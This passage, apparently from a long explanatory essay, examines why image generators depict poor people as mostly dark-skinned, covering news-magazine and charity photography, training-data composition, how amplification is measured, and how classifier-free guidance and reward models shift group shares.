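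| Group | Share of poor Americans | Share of poor people in the magazine pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 29% | 62% |
| Under 18 | 40% | 43% |
| Over 64 | 11% | 2% |
| In paid work (among those aged 18 to 64) | 51% | 15% |

The magazines showed about the right share of children but almost no old people and few workers. The distortion was worse for Black people. In reality, 42% of poor Black adults of working age had a job, compared with 12% of those in the pictures. For other poor adults of working age, the figures were 54% and 27%. All 36 poor people pictured in stories about the "underclass" were Black, compared with 40% of the 52 in stories about employment programmes. Gilens treats the low share in stories on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as meaningful, but that share, 17%, is one person out of six.

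Gilens checked whether the magazines showed so many poor Black people because of where photographers worked. In the ten largest metropolitan areas, Black people made up 32% of the poor, hardly more than in the country as a whole. Their share reached 61% only in neighbourhoods where at least four in ten residents were poor. A photographer on a deadline who went straight to such a neighbourhood would have returned with roughly the magazines' mix, but fewer than one in ten poor Americans lived there. Photographers took between 400 and 4,000 photographs for a single story, so photo editors had plenty to choose from. The editors Gilens interviewed guessed, on average, that 42% of poor Americans were Black, which was too high but well below the share in their own magazines.

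One of Gilens's possible explanations, which bears directly on image generators, is that editors want pictures that readers will recognise at once as showing a poor person. If readers already associate poverty with Black people, a Black face makes the picture easier to recognise, and an editor may sense this without realising that race is the reason. Skin colour then becomes a visible marker of poverty, like torn clothes and ruined houses. Gilens admits that this is speculative. He thinks the pattern across topics suggests that editors hold unconscious stereotypes, since Black people appear most often in the least sympathetic stories.

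The association between Black people and poverty in news pictures is fairly recent. According to TalkPoverty, an American website about poverty, the share of poverty stories with pictures of Black people rose from 27% in 1964 to 72% in 1967. Gilens cites census figures showing that Black people made up between 27% and 32% of the poor from 1961 to 1995, so a change in who was poor cannot explain the jump.

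Gilens had sorted people only into Black and not Black, but later researchers counted more groups. Clawson and Trice (2000), in *Poverty as We Know It*, identified Hispanic and Asian American people separately in 149 photographs from five magazines between 1993 and 1998. Van Doorn (2015), in *Pre- and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States*, examined Gilens's three magazines for the years 1992 to 2010 and found that Black people were still overrepresented and Hispanic people were underrepresented. Black people were most overrepresented in stories about welfare, in unsympathetic coverage, and during periods of economic growth and low unemployment. So the depiction of poor people also varied with how much blame the story put on them.

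Findings on children are less consistent. *Begging for Change*, a small study of *Time*, cites Clawson and Trice as finding that magazines exaggerated the share of children among the poor, but only seven of its own 61 pictures showed children alone.

All of this evidence concerns American print and television, mostly from before the web was large. It shows how professionals chose pictures of poor people. Some of those pictures, and many later ones made in the same way, have presumably reached the web, but nobody has traced them into a training set.

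### Photographs that raise money

Aid organisations are an important source of pictures of poor countries, and they have a different reason to prefer visible markers of poverty. A fundraising appeal has to show a stranger within a second or two that somebody needs help. A thin child in dirty clothes, alone and looking into the camera, does this better than a family eating dinner, even if the family is just as poor. Other common pictures also show the helper. Beathe Øgård, president of a Norwegian student aid organisation, describes "the faces of white Westerners among a myriad of poor African children" in Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white* (2023). She complains that such pictures give no context and portray Africa as a single country.

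People in the aid sector have made this complaint since the 1980s, when pictures of starving children dominated appeals for the famine in Ethiopia. European aid organisations adopted a code of conduct on images in 1989. Critics later called the genre "poverty porn", meaning pictures that use suffering to attract attention and money. They mainly object that the people shown appear only as victims, with no name, no work and no say in how others see them. According to Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI*, the debate seemed settled until organisations began to generate such pictures instead of taking them.

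The photographs had changed less than the debate about them. *The Use of Imagery in Global Health* (2022) analysed pictures in reports on infectious disease and found power imbalances by race, geography and gender. Michigan Public reported that the study covered roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations, dating back to 2015. Some showed African people out of context, and others showed vulnerable-looking Black children. In response, the *Lancet* journals' editors promised new image guidelines and conceded that journals had paid too little attention to whether their pictures "induce pity rather than empathy".

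Pictures chosen to raise money are an unrepresentative sample of how poor people live, which is a problem when a generator learns from the whole collection. Defenders of these pictures argue that they raise money for people who need it and that the hunger they show is often real. That may justify a particular appeal, but it doesn't make the collection more representative.

### What the open collections contain

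The companies behind the leading commercial generators do not publish their training pictures, so the evidence comes from open collections such as LAION, which developers used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The most direct test would be to count who appears in every picture whose caption contains "poor", "poverty" or "homeless", but no one seems to have published such a count. It would have to exclude the many captions that use these words for something other than people, such as poor lighting or homeless animals.

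Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, come closest to answering this question. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people across an entire collection of some 400 million captioned pictures. The classifiers marked race as unclear for more than half of these people and labelled about 28% of the total as White, roughly four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group.

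They then searched the original captions for 63 words related to crime. In the pictures whose captions contained these words, the share of Black people was 51% higher than in the whole collection, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher (about triple), and the share of white people was 22% lower. Pictures captioned with an unflattering word can therefore show a different mix of people from the rest of a training set, and one would expect the same pattern for "poor".

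But even with an association of that size, most of the crime-related pictures could still show white people. If white people start out four times as common as Black people and the two shares shift by those amounts, white people still outnumber Black people by about two to one in those pictures. A skew of the same size in captions about poverty would not by itself explain why a generator makes most poor people dark-skinned. The skew for poverty may be larger, or something in training or generation may add to it.

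Girrbach and colleagues have one result on poverty itself. They had a language model write a new description of every person, then looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each of 14 groups, defined by gender and race. "Poverty & hunger" and "poverty" were both among the top 20 topics for Black women, and neither was for any other group. This is weak evidence, because the model may have introduced the stereotype when it wrote the descriptions, and the analysis did not use the original captions, which a generator learns from. The method is also noisy, since the same list for Black women includes curling, calf roping and volcanic eruptions.

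Another approach is to test a model trained on the collection. CLIP models score how well a caption fits a picture. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested one trained on two billion LAION pairs, using face photographs balanced by race and gender and captions such as "a photo of a welfare-dependent person". The pictures showed only faces, so clothes and surroundings could hardly affect the score. The behaviour word most strongly linked to Black faces was "welfare-dependent", and the health word was "underprivileged". Both effects were small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" was about five times as strong. The researchers' word list also includes "poor" and "homeless", but they traced only seven words, all occupations, back to the training captions.

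CLIP may also have shaped LAION itself. The people who assembled LAION used a CLIP model to discard pairs of pictures and captions that matched badly. If that model associated poverty with looking ragged, it would have given a lower score to a caption about poverty when the person pictured looked ordinary, and the filter would have removed more of those pairs. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by scoring such pairs with the same model.

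The geography of these collections is better documented. Basu and colleagues looked at captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. Of those that indicated a country, 48% indicated the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% a country in Africa and 1.8% a country in South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). The shares also varied greatly with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% in Spanish captions.

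A continent that supplies few of the pictures can still shape how the generator depicts poverty, because the generator responds to the proportions among pictures that match the prompt. A place that is rare in the whole collection can be common among the pictures matching one word. Having few ordinary pictures of a country makes this worse, because charity photographs then make up more of what the model learns about it. The subjects of the pictures also differ between countries. Basu and colleagues' pictures from Norway were mainly of mountains, views and bridges, while those from Mexico included the police and migrants.

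### Asking for the roles to be reversed

In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev, with Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens, tried to get the commercial image generator Midjourney to break the conventions of charity photography (*Reflections before the storm*, *Lancet Global Health*, 2023). They asked it for Black African doctors caring for suffering white children. It could draw either group alone, but failed when they asked for both together. In more than 300 pictures, the children were always Black. In 22 of them, by Alenichev's estimate, the doctors were white, which is the arrangement the prompt was meant to reverse.

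Requests for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 pictures, 25 of which showed white men in beads and bold prints. One picture showed a Black healer with a white child, the only success of the experiment, but the child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces. A request for an HIV patient receiving care, with no race mentioned, produced 150 pictures, and the patient was Black in 148 of them (99%). Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, but the proportion is lower than 99%.

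Alenichev told the American broadcaster NPR, whose report Michigan Public republished, that this was not a rigorous study. Generators of that period often mixed up the features of two people in one prompt, which may explain part of the result: "Black African" may have spread from the doctor to the child. The researchers did not report how often this happened with unrelated features, such as hair colour, for comparison. However, simple confusion should sometimes have produced a white doctor with a white child, and the reported errors tended towards Black patients. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* reproduces one that ended with the word "photojournalism", the genre in which the convention is strongest.

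Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, had a similar problem with Midjourney when he wanted pictures of stylish older Africans at a fashion show. He typed "elegant African man on the runway" and got people in tattered clothes who looked poor. He eventually solved the problem by giving the program about 40 pictures to imitate, including photographs of fashion shows and of his own parents.

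## Do the models exaggerate stereotypes or only repeat them?

A generator trained on charity appeals and news photographs could respond to "a poor person" with mostly dark-skinned people in torn clothes because it copies those pictures, but it may also draw such people more often than they appear in its training data. Amplification means that an association is stronger in the generated pictures than in a baseline. The simplest measure is a group's share of the generated pictures minus its share of the baseline.

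Most of the disagreement is about what to compare the generated pictures with. Researchers have used the real population, image search results, all the training pictures whose captions contain a certain word, and only those training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. The same output can look exaggerated by one comparison and faithful by another. For example, 62% of the poor people pictured in the news magazines that Gilens studied were Black, compared with 29% of poor people in the real population. If a generator learned only from those magazines and also made 62% of its poor people Black, it would exceed the real share by 33 percentage points but match its training pictures.

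The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic:

generated − population = (generated − training) + (training − population)

A generator exaggerates a stereotype only to the extent that the stereotype appears in a larger share of its images than of its training images. The rest of the stereotyping was already in the training images.

For poverty, even the population baseline depends on which population is counted. According to census figures in *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025), 44% of people in poverty in the United States are white and 28.4% are Hispanic. The white share would be far lower worldwide, so a generator that depicted 20% of poor people as white would look skewed compared with the American figures but might not compared with the global ones.

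### Software developers, cooks and chefs

In the best-known comparison with a real population, Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 faces with Stable Diffusion for each of ten occupations and compared them with American labour statistics. They classified the faces with CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also uses to process prompts. For each gender and race, they averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of photographs of people who identified that way, then assigned each generated face to the closest average. By this method, 99% of the "software developer" faces were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Every face for "nurse", "housekeeper" and "flight attendant" was closest to the female average.

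For cooks and chefs, Stable Diffusion reversed a real imbalance instead of exaggerating it. The model made most cooks non-white and most chefs white, but in the American workforce, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identified as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the images still fit a stereotype that ties white skin to better-paid work.

The 99% figure is imprecise because each face had to count as white, Black or Asian, and a face only slightly closer to the white average counted as fully white. That probably can't explain a gap of 43 points. Bianchi and colleagues also chose some of the ten occupations because earlier research had covered them or because they were known to be imbalanced, but large gaps are common in wider samples too. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite a test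 of 43 occupations in which only eight came within five points of the American workforce figures.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How I Met Your Bias* that such a gap shouldn't be called amplification, because a comparison with labour statistics can't show whether Stable Diffusion exaggerated the bias in its training pictures or merely copied it. Developers need better pictures or captions to fix copied bias, but they need to change how they train or run the model if it exaggerates.

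The objection is right about causes, but Bianchi and colleagues followed their own definition, which concerns the exaggeration of real-world associations. Their comparison is also more useful to a teacher who wants a picture of a software developer and doesn't care where the error came from.

### What a search engine shows for the same words

Porikli and Porikli used Google image search as a baseline, comparing some 8,000 search results with 16,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 generated from the same prompts. The clearest difference was in pictures of places. When the prompt used favourable words such as "beautiful" or "rich", 99% of the pictures from both generators looked Western, compared with about 62% of Google's. When it used words such as "poor" or "underdeveloped", the Western share of Stable Diffusion's pictures fell to 33%, and 37% looked African.

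For pictures of people, they report that race differed much less between flattering and unflattering prompts in Google's search results than in the generated images. Google still showed mostly men for unflattering traits, actions and emotions. They give no percentages for the people in the search results.

The comparison suggests that the web holds a wider mix of pictures than these generators produce. But a search engine shows a ranked selection, and its operator can adjust the ranking after complaints. Google's favourable places were 62% Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern, and none were African. Search results also aren't the pictures the generators learned from, so the gap doesn't show whether training or generation added to the stereotypes.

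### Training captions are not like prompts

To find out, researchers need a generator whose training pictures they can search. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on the English part of LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions named the job and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". They kept pictures with a single face and used CLIP to classify it as male or female. In a check on 200 pictures, CLIP agreed with the majority of seven human judges 98% of the time.

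Their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. It shows how much further the output is from an even split than the training pictures are. For engineers, women made up 20.6% of the training pictures and 2.6% of the faces that version 1.4 generated from the first of those prompts, so A is 47.4 − 29.4, or 18 points. For nurses, the share of women rose from 88.8% to 100%, which gives 11.2 points.

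On average, version 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points. This was puzzling because a well-trained generator should roughly reproduce the proportions in its training pictures, so Seshadri and colleagues looked for an explanation in the captions.

About 60% of the captions gave the person's gender, through words such as "woman" and "he" or through a first name, but the prompts never did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. Among the pictures of mechanics, captions gave the gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Across occupations, the fewer women there were in the pictures, the more likely captions were to give a woman's gender (a correlation of −0.46).

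How much a generator appears to exaggerate depends on which training pictures it is compared with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures of engineers, 250 of them women (25%). Half the captions mention gender, and 190 of those 500 pictures show women. The other 500 captions just say "engineer", and 60 of those pictures show women (12%). If a generator asked for "an engineer" draws women 10% of the time, that is 15 percentage points below the share in all the training pictures, but only 2 points below the share in pictures whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

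The narrower comparison is a fairer test of the generator because training pairs each picture with its caption. A picture captioned "female engineer" teaches the network what to draw for that phrase, but has less influence on what it draws for "engineer" alone.

The published figures for mechanics allow a rough version of the same calculation. Women made up 17.6% of the training pictures, and excluding pictures whose captions gave a gender would lower that to about 9%. Women made up 1.6% of the mechanics' faces that version 1.4 generated, so the captions account for about half of the gap between the training pictures and the generated faces.

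The captions and prompts also differ in ways other than gender. Captions with the word "president" often concerned the president of a company or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to select the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. They also combined this selection with removing captions that gave a gender. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

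| Training pictures used as the baseline | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that don't give a gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions most like the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Captions most like the prompt that don't give a gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Better matching removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder was small enough to be chance for "A photo of the face of…" but not for "A portrait photo of…". Nobody has explained why the portrait wording produced so many more men.

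In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but that figure understates the generator's tendency to amplify, because many captions specified a gender, which Stable Diffusion drew correctly 98% of the time. For captions that specified none, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

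### What the averages leave out

These results are good evidence that most of the apparent exaggeration came from an unequal comparison. They are weaker evidence that Stable Diffusion copied its training pictures faithfully, because the average omits some of the largest changes. The formula makes sense only when the training and generated pictures have the same majority gender, so the researchers excluded occupations where the majority changed. It changed for five occupations with every prompt and in both versions. One was "supervisor", where women made up 65% of the people in the training pictures but only 5% to 21% in the generated ones.

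Some switches went against the stereotype. Women made up 30% of the surgeons in the training pictures, but 82.5% of those that version 1.4 drew for the prompt "A photo of the face of a surgeon". For "A portrait photo of a surgeon", the share was 15.6%. The measure counts a job that became more balanced as negative amplification, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average near zero.

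The evidence is also incomplete for the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use one that OpenAI trained on pictures it has not published. Associations in those pictures could affect the generated images even if they don't appear in LAION.

The matched comparison also doesn't make the output any more balanced for users. People type short prompts, and the images these produce are still more male than the full set of engineers in LAION. But the matching shows where much of the skew comes from, so developers could try to reduce it by rewriting the training captions to look more like real requests.

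The wider literature does not yet fully reflect this correction. In their survey, Smith and colleagues define amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, and give the example that "engineer" produced about 10% women although the training set had 25%. Those numbers come from the introduction to Seshadri and colleagues' paper, where they illustrate the comparison that Seshadri and colleagues go on to criticise. Their detailed results for engineers are 20.6% women in the training data and between 0% and 10.6% in the output, depending on the model version and the prompt. Smith and colleagues also list Bianchi and colleagues' work as an example of amplification, although its baseline was labour statistics, not training data.

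### Tests on other words and without words

Girrbach and colleagues looked for the link between training pictures and output across a much wider vocabulary, using Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate 742,000 pictures for 3,710 jobs, roles and traits. For words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M captions, they compared the share of women in the output with the share in the training pictures. The training shares explained about 64% of the variation in the output shares for both versions.

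This is strong evidence that the training pictures largely determine which words produce men and which produce women, but it is little help in judging whether the models exaggerate. If a generator doubled every departure from an even split, a straight line would still fit the results perfectly, with a steeper slope. The unexplained third could include amplification, the indirect influence of related words, or measurement error. Girrbach and colleagues also used every caption containing a word, whether or not it gave a gender, so their baseline has the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

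Another way to avoid the caption problem is to remove text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on two labelled collections, one of celebrity faces and one of clothing. These generators take no prompt and produce more pictures of the same kind. The researchers also left out guidance, a technique that can reduce variety. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones, then compared how often each feature appeared in the two sets.

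For features that are usually clearly present or absent, the diffusion models' output differed from the real pictures by an average of 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for clothing. For features that vary by degree, the average differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of these larger differences to the classifier, which scores each picture and counts the feature as present if the score is above a cut-off. When many pictures score close to the cut-off, a slight change in appearance moves many of them across it.

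Skin tone varies by degree, so this warning applies to any count of "light" and "dark" faces. In the family-income experiment by Maurya and colleagues, the average low-income face was only just in the light range, so a small shift in tone could change the count considerably. Comparing the full range of tones would be safer.

The small differences suggest that a diffusion model does not necessarily exaggerate whatever is common in its training pictures. But Zhang and colleagues measured the size of each change, not its direction, so a shift toward the majority counted the same as a shift away from it. They also used models far simpler than a commercial generator and tested how often features appeared overall, whereas a stereotype links one feature to another.

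Other researchers have found cases where models amplify biases in their training data. Roos and colleagues cite a diffusion model that, according to human judges, strengthened the link between birds and their backgrounds in a small collection. In their own experiments, they raised or lowered the bias of an already trained model by changing only the settings used to generate pictures. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence as a whole inconclusive, but they cite a study that found amplification in Stable Diffusion when it selected LAION pictures by how well they visually matched the prompt instead of by their captions.

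*BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight generators, suggests that the training data ties groups to particular roles. If Black people were merely rare in the training pictures, a generator should draw too few of them for every prompt, but all eight leaned toward discrimination. Bianchi and colleagues' results fit this argument, since the same generator drew hardly any dark-skinned software developers and mostly dark-skinned poor people. The argument counts against rarity as the only cause. But a generator that exaggerated a faint association would produce the same pattern, so the output alone can't show whether the models repeat stereotypes or exaggerate them.

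### How much of this applies to poverty

Nobody seems to have run the matched test for poverty. The studies that cover poverty use other baselines or none. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that three generators all associated poverty with dark-skinned men, but it did not compare their pictures with training pictures. Ding and colleagues did not make that comparison for SDXL's pictures of homeless people either.

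Wilson and colleagues' study of stigmatised identities, which has "bias amplification" in its title, compared each version of Stable Diffusion with the earlier ones, with its own pictures of a person with no label, and with three collections of real face photographs. SDXL strengthened the link between poverty and dark skin compared with the earlier versions and with its unlabelled pictures. The researchers suggest that a model may rely too heavily on a few examples when it has too few training pictures of stigmatised people, but they did not test this against the training pictures.

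The results on gender and jobs suggest that a generator's images of poor people partly copy the training pictures captioned as showing poverty. They don't predict how large a gap would remain between the two after matching captions to prompts, and matching could even widen it. For jobs, the pictures whose captions left out gender showed a more stereotyped mix than the whole set. For poverty, the mix depends on whose race caption writers mention. If they treat white people as the default, they will mention race more often when the person is Black, so the pictures whose captions leave out race will show a smaller share of Black people than the whole set.

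Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 pictures captioned as showing poor people have Black subjects. Caption writers mention race for 30% of the pictures with Black subjects and 5% of the rest. That leaves 850 pictures whose captions don't mention race, and 280 of them (33%) show Black people. If the generator made 60% of its poor people Black, the gap would be 20 points against all the pictures and 27 against the matched ones. If caption writers instead mentioned race mainly when a poor person was white, because they found that surprising, matching would shrink the gap, as it did for engineers.

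Race is also harder to measure than gender. When Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to classify 648 pictures by race or ethnicity, the pair's agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried to relate race in the training pictures to race in models' behaviour, but found the results inconclusive because too few of the words they studied appeared often enough with non-white people. A test for poverty could have the same shortage.

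The test would start with LAION captions that clearly describe a poor person but mention no race, gender or country. Researchers would measure the skin tones in those pictures, generate new pictures from both short prompts and the captions themselves, and compare the full range of tones. Much of the material already exists. Girrbach and colleagues have labelled the people in LAION-400M, and their 742,000 generated pictures probably include poor and homeless people, since one of their word lists contains both terms. Only the companies could run the test on current commercial generators.

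## How can the generation process make a common feature nearly universal?

A group can dominate a generator's pictures of poor people without dominating the training pictures captioned as poor, because developers rarely set up a generator just to reproduce the mix of pictures in its training data. They use guidance to make the pictures follow the prompt, and many also tune the model towards pictures people like or compress it to run faster. All of these can reduce variety.

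### Two predictions at every step

Almost all modern diffusion models use a form of guidance that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the program deletes some captions at random, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with a caption and without one. When a user asks for a picture, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The generator then exaggerates the difference:

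guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

The number w sets the strength of the guidance. At w = 0, the generator uses the prediction made with the prompt. Suppose that at one point in the picture the network predicts noise of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. With w = 2, the generator uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is well above both predictions.

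Developers accept this distortion because unguided pictures tend to look incoherent and stray from the prompt, as Bradley and Nakkiran note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). But guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans tried guidance strengths (w) from 0 to 4 on a standard collection of labelled photographs. As a set, the generated pictures most closely resembled the real ones at w = 0.1 or 0.3. A score that rewards easily recognisable objects was highest at w = 4, where the pictures varied much less. Ho and Salimans warned that this loss of variety could do harm in applications where the training data under-represents something.

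### What guidance does to a group's share

The predicted noise indicates how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. In mathematical terms, it is proportional to the slope of the logarithm of the probability. Adding and subtracting predictions therefore amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities. If this carried through to the finished picture x, the chance of generating x would be proportional to

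p(x | prompt)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

where p(x | prompt) is its probability given the prompt and p(x) its probability with no prompt. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) gives this idealised result, and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes it as reweighting: guidance favours pictures that the prompt makes more likely than they would otherwise be.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of all training pictures of people and 60% of those captioned as poor. With w = 2, the group's weight is 0.6³/0.2² = 5.4, and everyone else's is 0.4³/0.8² = 0.1, so the group would make up 5.4/5.5, or about 98%, of the output. The table gives the results for other values of w and for groups that are more common in the training pictures overall, with the group's share of pictures captioned as poor held at 60%.

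| Guidance strength w | Group is 20% of all people | Group is 60% of all people | Group is 70% of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 98% | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 60% | 20% |

Guidance strengthens whatever distinguishes pictures captioned as poor from pictures of people in general, which is not always what most pictures captioned as poor show. A group that is equally common in both sets keeps its share however strong the guidance. A group that makes up 70% of all people and 60% of poor people becomes a minority in the output, although it is a majority in both sets.

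Visible markers of poverty distinguish these pictures better than skin colour does. In the earlier invented example, torn clothes appeared in 74% of the pictures captioned as showing poverty. If torn clothes appear in 1% of all pictures of people, they would appear in more than 99% of the output even at w = 1.

The same arithmetic can turn a majority into a minority. In LAION-400M, white people were about four times as common as Black people overall and would be about twice as common in pictures with crime-related captions. With w = 2, Black people would outnumber white people in the output by nearly two to one. Those captions concerned crime, not poverty, so the result only illustrates how a moderate skew could produce the imbalance that audits have found in pictures of poor people.

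These calculations treat each group as a single kind of picture. They assume that the word "poor" changes the rest of the picture (the clothes, the street, the light) about equally for every group. If it changes the pictures of one group more, that group's share will differ from the figure in the table.

### Why real guidance follows the formula only roughly

The formula describes finished pictures, but guidance combines the probabilities of noisy pictures with and without the prompt at each noise level. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that combining the probabilities of clean pictures and then adding noise gives a different result, and they prove that guidance does not always produce the mix in the formula.

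In one of their examples, each picture is a single number. The numbers that match the prompt have a variance of 1, and all the numbers together have a variance of 2. With w = 2, the formula predicts an output variance of 0.5. The actual variance is about 0.39 if the generator adds fresh noise at every step and 0.25 if it does not, so the formula underestimates how much variety guidance removes. In another example, the prompt picks out one of two widely separated clusters, and the formula predicts almost no change, but real guidance still shifts the output.

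*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models unprompted images as one featureless cloud and prompted images as several distinct clusters, because networks produce poor images without a prompt. In this model, guidance exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster and also pulls the output towards one central image, the one the generator would produce if the starting noise were zero everywhere.

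They tested for this pull in FLUX.2 Klein, an open model, using prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two options when generated without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right or a flower in one of two colours. They ran each prompt from the same 512 starting noises at five guidance strengths, up to w = 11. As guidance increased, more pictures showed the option in the central picture, though the other option never disappeared. The main graph covers the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller than it shows.

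This result makes the middle column of the table less reassuring. A prompt for a fox gives no reason to prefer left or right, so under the formula an even split should stay even, but such splits drifted. A group that is equally common among poor people and people in general might therefore also gain or lose share, though the tests did not cover skin colour, sex or age.

### Changing the settings of a trained model

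Roos and colleagues tested how such settings affect bias by training small diffusion models on sets of pictures they could control. One set contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit had its own colour in a fixed share of the pictures, such as 90%. Another contained faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. After training, the researchers left the models unchanged and varied only how they generated pictures.

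Stronger guidance increased how often the generated pictures showed the artificial link, for both digits and faces. The link was weaker than in the training pictures when guidance was weak and steps were few, but it exceeded the training level when guidance was strong.

An exception among the digits supports the idea that guidance exaggerates differences. With ten digits and w = 12, the link grew stronger for the digits 0 to 5, which had extreme colours such as pure red and pure blue. It weakened for 6 to 8, which had intermediate colours, and vanished for 9, which had grey, a colour close to the average of all the backgrounds. Guidance pushes pictures away from that average.

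The number of steps also mattered, with more steps producing more bias. On one set of digits, the share of backgrounds with the expected colour ranged from 46% to 74% depending on the number of steps, with little visible change in quality. The paper is inconsistent about how biased that training set was, so these figures are better evidence of how much the number of steps affects bias than of whether generation amplifies the bias in the training data.

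Some generators also add fresh random noise while making a picture. Roos and colleagues expected this to produce more rare pictures, but it strengthened the bias. Noise added at the start or near the end made almost no difference, which suggests that the background colour settled in between. The researchers suspect that most routes from noise to picture lead to the common result, so a random jump usually lands on one of them. They also suspect that using few steps causes numerical errors that happen to push some pictures towards rare results. In theory, an unguided generator with a perfect network and very small steps should produce the same mix with or without fresh noise, so both effects probably come from imperfections in the process.

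For a realistic case, they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. An automatic quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising. Labelling errors may explain part of the change, since an AI model judged each person's gender and may have made more mistakes on the rougher pictures. The researchers did not vary guidance in this test or estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training pictures, so the result does not establish that the model amplified that share. It suggests that settings alone cannot fix a strong default, because even the number of steps that produced the most women left 95% of the lawyers male.

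### Tuning for pictures that people prefer

After training an image generator, many developers use a reward model, which scores pictures roughly as people would. Its makers usually train it on people's choices between generated pictures. Developers use the scores to tune the generator, filter its training data or choose which of several pictures to show.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether higher scores come at the expense of some groups. They gave three fast generators prompts that covered 15 occupations without mentioning race or gender. First they searched for starting noises that would produce, for example, a Black woman from a prompt for a doctor working in a hospital. Then they adjusted the noise in 100 small steps to raise the picture's score, and used an automatic classifier to compare the person before and after.

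With HPS, a widely used reward model, 89.2% of the people first classified as non-White ended up classified as White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward, another reward model, and 36.2% with CLIP, a caption-matching model. People first classified as White almost always stayed in that category. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

When the researchers adjusted the starting noise to lower the score instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. If any adjustment to noise found by search returned the generator to its default, this one would have done so too. The scores themselves therefore seem to drive much of the change. The experiment did not retrain any generator, so it shows the direction in which these scores push images, but not how far tuning has moved any product.

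Tuning with a reward model could make the poor people in generated images lighter-skinned or darker-skinned, depending on the reward model. HPS and ImageReward gave images of White people the highest scores even with unflattering words such as "dishonest", so tuning with them might make poor people whiter. A third reward model, VQAScore, ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions but much lower for unflattering ones, so tuning with it could strengthen the association between poverty and dark skin. The choice of reward model can also affect gender bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, found that adding HPS version 2.0 to CLIP raised a measure of gender bias from −0.07 to 0.60, but adding version 2.1 made no clear difference on average.

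Choosing the best of several pictures can remove variety without any retraining. Suppose a system generates four pictures of a person and shows the user only the one that its reward model scores highest. Suppose also that 60% of the system's pictures show one group, and the reward model always scores that group higher. The user would then see someone from outside the group only if all four pictures showed people from outside it, which happens 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the time. Real scores also depend on sharpness, composition and other qualities, so the effect would be smaller.

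### Making a model faster

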